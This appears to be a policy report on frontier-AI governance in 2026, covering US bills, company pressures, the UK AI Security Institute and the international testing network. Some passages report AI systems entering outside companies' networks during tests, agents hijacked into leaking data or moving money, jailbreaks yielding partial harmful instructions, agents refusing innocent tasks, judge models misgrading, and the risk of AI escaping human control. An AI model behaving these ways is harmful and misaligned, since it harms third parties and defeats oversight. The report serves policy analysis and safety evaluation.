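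The companies are also under strong commercial pressure. According to press reports that Basu cites, Anthropic's leaked investor prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That is some evidence of restraint, but a company that has to keep raising money at such valuations will find each delay harder to justify.

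Voluntary disclosure has worked better in at least one case. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public and withheld their methods. At the meeting on 3 December, officials and the six companies repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. The companies had good reasons to cooperate, because they also depend on that cryptography and could gain little by hiding the problem. A company has a much stronger reason to stay silent about a flaw in a model it is about to sell.

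Earlier promises give mixed evidence about whether the six companies will keep these. Few of the companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul had published one within six months, but many more did so before the deadline, which suggests that a firm date helps. It is easy to check whether the companies meet the December deadlines, since anyone can ask a company in January for the name of its auditor, but the quality of the work is harder to check. In particular, outsiders will struggle to find out whether the auditor was free to look where it wanted, because under the accord its reports go to the company's own board.

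Several of the companies have themselves called for more than self-regulation. Amodei wanted mandatory testing as early as the San Francisco meeting in 2024, and OpenAI has asked for a stronger federal centre. In early December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". The record supports a weaker claim than the one Sacks makes. It shows that leading developers will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety, but it gives no assurance about companies that are unwilling to, and outsiders still have no way to tell which companies those are.

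### A new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and to be the subject of hearings and subpoenas.

After the Democrats' victory, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. Transformer concluded that strong legislation had become much more likely. The result also weakens the warning that Leading the Future tried to send legislators when it targeted the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

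The outgoing Congress had proposed many AI bills but passed few. Eleven cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

In July the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have required model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's aim as setting uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally signed on to it, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

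Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's bill and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. He thought the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Anthropic's record is better than this draft alone suggests, since it had backed SB 53 and paid for a campaign in favour of safeguards, but even a company that asks for regulation may want a mild version of it.

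### Three bills compared

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas eighteen months earlier the House had voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

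| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
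| Before release | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Developer needs approval | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence from the regulator before putting an advanced model on the market. Under a blocking power, developers could go ahead unless the regulator stopped them. A regulator short of staff would delay harmless models under licensing and let dangerous ones through under a blocking power, so the choice depends partly on how well Congress funds the regulator.

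Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration rejects the word "licensing", but it used an export licence to take Fable 5 off the market in June. A statute could at least settle in advance what a developer has to show and who decides, though the details would depend on the final text.

On liability, Hashim and colleagues single out the SAFE AI Act, which would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In the summer's incidents, for example, a company whose systems Claude had entered during a test would have a claim against Anthropic for the damage. Under ordinary negligence law, the company would usually have to prove that the developer had been careless, which is hard for an outsider who cannot see how the test was run. Liability also gives developers a reason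 to fix weaknesses that no regulator has thought of. It works badly for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

The SAFE AI Act would also cover testing before a developer uses a model internally. It would let the federal centre limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities or the resources they put into them, and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people directing the work. Unlike a voluntary pause, a limit that applied to every American developer would not put the more cautious ones at a disadvantage. It would not bind Chinese developers, so opponents will probably argue that it would make the United States lose its lead.

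The centre in its present state could not do this work. Suppose it placed ten evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the accord, at a cost of $250,000 a year for each person:

6 × 10 × $250,000 = $15 million

That is one and a half times its entire budget, not counting computing power. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would avoid much of this cost by using outside organisations. Those organisations' independence would depend on who chose and paid them, as it does under the accord.

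Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. If models' hacking abilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, the British institute's estimate from February 2026, they would grow about fourteenfold in that time:

2^(18/4.7) ≈ 14

Even at the institute's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, they would grow almost fivefold. A regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards, but rules designed for 2026 models could be out of date before companies had to follow them.

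The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Any such law would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress, because bills that have not passed expire with the old one on 3 January 2027.

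## The institutes outside the United States, 2025 to 2026

Britain's AI Safety Institute changed its name almost four months before the American one did. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. Its 2023 remit had included discrimination and disinformation, but observers took the new focus to mean that it would no longer work on algorithmic bias or freedom of speech.

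Despite its new name, the institute continued some of its earlier work on subjects outside security in the usual sense. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, its researchers found that training language models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive on political issues, but less accurate. That month the institute also reported that nearly 10% of people in Britain used chatbots and similar systems for emotional purposes every week. It also continued to study how people might lose control of AI.

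By February 2026 UK AISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release. Its testers had reportedly found several serious vulnerabilities in one model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch.

### Closer to the prime minister

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the science and technology department that housed the institute. He moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. He also created an AI Taskforce to lead the government's AI strategy and find opportunities for growth. In September he appointed Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed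 Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Leung's two posts let her represent the institute where ministers decide AI policy, but they also bring it closer to people whose job is to promote the industry. The American centre faced a similar risk that autumn, when its officials reportedly began answering to a White House office. So far, the American centre has lost permission to publish reports on leading American models, while the British institute has continued to publish unwelcome findings about them.

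Britain also gave its institute more money. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and developing technical standards. If spread over three years, for example, that would add about 60% to the £66 million a year the institute had reported.

The same package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab credits for using their models, with a face value of up to £200 million. The credits do not go to UK AISI, but a government that relies on two companies for part of its biological defences may become more reluctant to offend them.

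### Two more joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held two more joint testing exercises after its 2024 trial with Llama 3.1. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates the first to 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit. The members published the other in July 2025, when they met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

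| | February 2025 | July 2025: leaks and fraud | July 2025: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do safeguards work outside English? | Do AI agents act safely? | Which test settings change the result? |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two, unnamed | Two open models, unnamed |
| Languages | Ten | Nine | Not compared |
| Material | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language | Two public hacking benchmarks |
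| Lead | Singapore, with Japan and Britain | Singapore | Britain |

For the February exercise, the members translated English prompts into nine languages, including French, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu, and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks. A third model graded the answers as acceptable or not, and people fluent in each language then checked its grades.

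*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Malay and Telugu, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave partial or suggestive harmful instructions. An automatic grader that looks for a warning could easily accept such an answer, and the members concluded that people still had to check the subtler cases. They also found literal translation inadequate, because a prompt that keeps its English names and references does not realistically test how a model treats a speaker of another language.

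### Why agents scored so badly

The July exercise moved from question-answering to agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but the agent met a hijacking attempt meant to send private data or money elsewhere. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

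The larger model passed about 46% of its tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. The highest pass rate for any language was 57%. In the February exercise, where the models only answered questions, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The members cautioned that the two exercises used different models and subjects, but thought the drop might show that agents are harder to keep safe.

Part of the drop came from agents refusing innocent tasks or failing to complete them because they used a tool incorrectly, both of which also counted as failures. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. A 46% pass rate therefore does not mean that the model did harm in the other 54% of cases. Seah and colleagues recognised that testers should separate incompetence from unsafe behaviour, since a more capable model may make fewer mistakes but also commit fraud more effectively.

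The small number of tasks also limits comparisons between languages. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points:

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.04

A 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 8 points either way, so many of the gaps between languages could be due to chance. The gap between the two models' averages is much larger.

Two other models acted as judges. They disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. When an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, the judges classified the request as innocent. In another case, a judge detected that the agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal". These errors matter beyond this exercise because large evaluations increasingly rely on models for grading, which is slow for humans.

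In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office varied the settings to see which ones affected the results. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The members warned that more capable models might behave differently, and GPT-5.5's scores later kept rising as testers let it work for longer. The two models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the models look weaker than they were.

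The United States, which has the most frontier developers, did not take part in either of the two exercises in which the Network tested safeguards and agents. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten participating countries, but the reports themselves list nine members, none of them the United States.

### The Network changes its name

The United States did not leave the Network, however. In December 2025 its centre, CAISI, hosted the members in San Diego, where they confirmed the new name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The name no longer includes "safety", as MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to the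 Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became coordinator of the Network, whose first chair had been the United States.

NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would keep advocating for US interests. This follows the mandate Lutnick gave the centre in June 2025. The network's members still reached some technical agreement. On 13 February 2026 they published a list of agreed practices for automated evaluations, along with questions they had not settled. NIST noted that the list reflected much of CAISI's own work.

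### The first guide

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guide to good practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is meant for evaluators outside government and builds on a draft by NIST. It covers the work in order:

1. Decide why the test is needed and define exactly what it should measure.
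2. Choose existing benchmarks that measure it, and check that they are neither too easy nor likely to have appeared in the model's training data.
3. Design the procedure, including the prompts and the scoring.
4. Experiment with prompts and settings until the model performs at the level the test is meant to measure.
5. Run the test, keep records and look for faults.

The guide addresses a problem from the Network's first exercise, in which the American and British scores for the same model differed by more than nine points because of different prompts. It recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but that their choice of prompts depend on their question. To find out how well a particular prompt works, they should keep it fixed. To find out the most a model can do, they may need a different prompt for each model, because a prompt that suits one model can hide another's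 abilities.

It covers only automated tests, which the members chose because new evaluators are likely to start with them. It leaves out red-teaming, agents, tests that need expert judgement, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also excludes tests of how a model is inclined to behave, such as whether it deceives its overseers, and gives no advice on building new tests or interpreting the results. The members said they might cover other kinds of tests later. After Seoul they planned to turn to agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

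The institutes in Singapore, France and Canada published separate papers on testing AI. Singapore's institute considered how to test a whole product instead of only the model inside it. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to start by asking which decision a result could change. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and methods but withhold details that would help attackers, such as data about weapons or working jailbreaks.

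### Survival or loss of purpose

The Network may have survived by becoming technical. All ten founding members still belonged in 2026, including a US government that had refused to sign the Paris declaration and resisted foreign regulation of its companies. Members could agree on how to score a test even if they might not have agreed on a limit for acceptable risk. Even Adan and colleagues, who proposed an ambitious programme for the Network in 2024, advised it to leave the question of acceptable risk to others, because the answer depends on values more than evidence. A shared method also helps governments that disagree about policy, because they can discuss the same results.

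But the Network has left much of the same proposal undone. Adan and colleagues wanted it to build agreement on what a company's safety framework should contain, check whether companies were keeping their promises, and set up secure channels for sharing findings. The guide covers none of these. In San Francisco the members had suggested comparing each estimated risk with a level set in advance, but the guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it cannot help an official decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

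The joint tests were similarly limited. The institutes learned a good deal about method, but they did not test the models that worried governments most. The strongest results on unreleased models came from separate work by the British and American institutes, under agreements that gave the other members no access.

On balance, the Network survived as a place to improve tests, but the change of government in Washington ended much of its members' ambition to act together on the results. The loss was limited because the members had not yet made joint action an obligation, and had never given the Network deadlines, a budget or a procedure for making decisions.

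Smaller groups of members continued to work on agents. In 2026 the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026). The tests followed directly from the Vancouver results. Businesses are also likely to encounter such leaks, so the institutes could study them without first settling an argument about catastrophic risk.

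### Other members and newer bodies

Other governments were still founding institutes after the United States changed course. France created its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. Australia announced its institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million over four years. Kenya had not yet given details of an institute, but its officials wrote new fraud tasks for the July exercise and checked the results in Kiswahili.

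Australia also set up an Office of AI under its Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on 15 July 2026. The department's *Office of AI* describes plans for a legally binding standard with energy and water requirements for large data centres and copyright protection for Australian creators. These duties would be binding, unlike anything an institute can impose, but they address AI's local harms rather than the dangers of frontier models.

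India announced an AI safety institute on 30 January 2025. It works as a hub for universities and companies, which carry out projects on safety in India's languages and social conditions. Before founding it, officials had decided that it would concentrate on standards and on identifying risks and harm, not on regulation. They expected an initial budget of up to 200 million rupees, a little over $2 million. India is not a member of the Network.

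China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025. It links existing research institutions, including Tsinghua University, instead of housing its own testing staff in a ministry. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact in China, but China also remains outside the Network.

### The EU keeps its duties for frontier developers

The EU moved in the opposite direction to the United States on frontier models. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Developers have until August 2027 to comply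 for models that were on sale in Europe before August 2025.

The duties apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe, so a developer that did not have to report to the US government after January 2025 had binding EU obligations seven months later. A European code of practice explains how to meet them. According to the Network's guide, the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is not an accident of the test's design), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the same result). This makes the Network's technical work more useful in practice, because a shared method can help a regulator decide whether a company's evidence is good enough.

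In November 2025 the European Commission did propose postponing a different part of the law, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as software that ranks job applicants. Under the proposal, these rules could be delayed from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the Commission proposed August 2028 instead of August 2027.

These proposals resemble Colorado's changes more than Trump's repeal of the federal reporting duty. Colorado also delayed and then loosened its rules on automated decisions, and businesses in both Colorado and the EU complained about the cost of rules that reach many ordinary companies. The Commission did not propose to postpone the duties of frontier developers.

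### From New Delhi to Shenzhen

India hosted the next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The Network's members planned to continue their discussions there, so the technical work had become one activity at a much broader event.

After American and Chinese leaders met at a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). In its account, China said AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice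 of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

An incident channel could be useful even between rivals. If an American model broke into a Chinese company's network during a test, officials would need a quick way to explain that it was not a deliberate attack. But the channel would help only after something had gone wrong, and it would not give either country the right to examine the other's models.

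### Burnham's compact

Burnham wanted a wider agreement, and at the United Nations in September 2026 he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up one set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called super intelligence, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. That month a group of heads of state issued a joint call for control of frontier models. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded for the Future of Life Institute that governments should push companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. In this process, AI builds more capable AI without people taking part.

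UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, drew more attention to the same danger when they wrote to Burnham on 29 November. They reported evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development. They wrote that recursive self-improvement was still highly uncertain but had "come a lot closer in recent months". They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their conclusion, about which they were also "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

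The letter is the best evidence that the British institute still cared about safety after dropping the word from its name. Loss of control had been part of its remit in 2023, and three years later the institute raised it with the prime minister. Burnham read passages aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day and promised to publish the letter that afternoon, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

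Burnham told the committee that he would seek an agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact's central principle, set out by the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that humans must always keep control over AI systems. The other principles cover transparency, independent verification of how companies develop AI, and sharing its benefits widely.

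The central principle may be the easiest to agree on. China used almost the same words after Shenzhen, and the six companies that signed Trump's accord promised to monitor their models and keep them from hacking other systems. Verification is much harder because someone would have to inspect models and training inside the companies, most of which are American or Chinese, and both governments would worry about exposing secrets to a rival. The Network could supply test methods, but it has no inspectors and China is not a member. Britain would also be asking other countries for independent checks that its own law did not require at the start of the year.

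Timing is another difficulty, because the G20 leaders are due to meet in November 2027 and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act.
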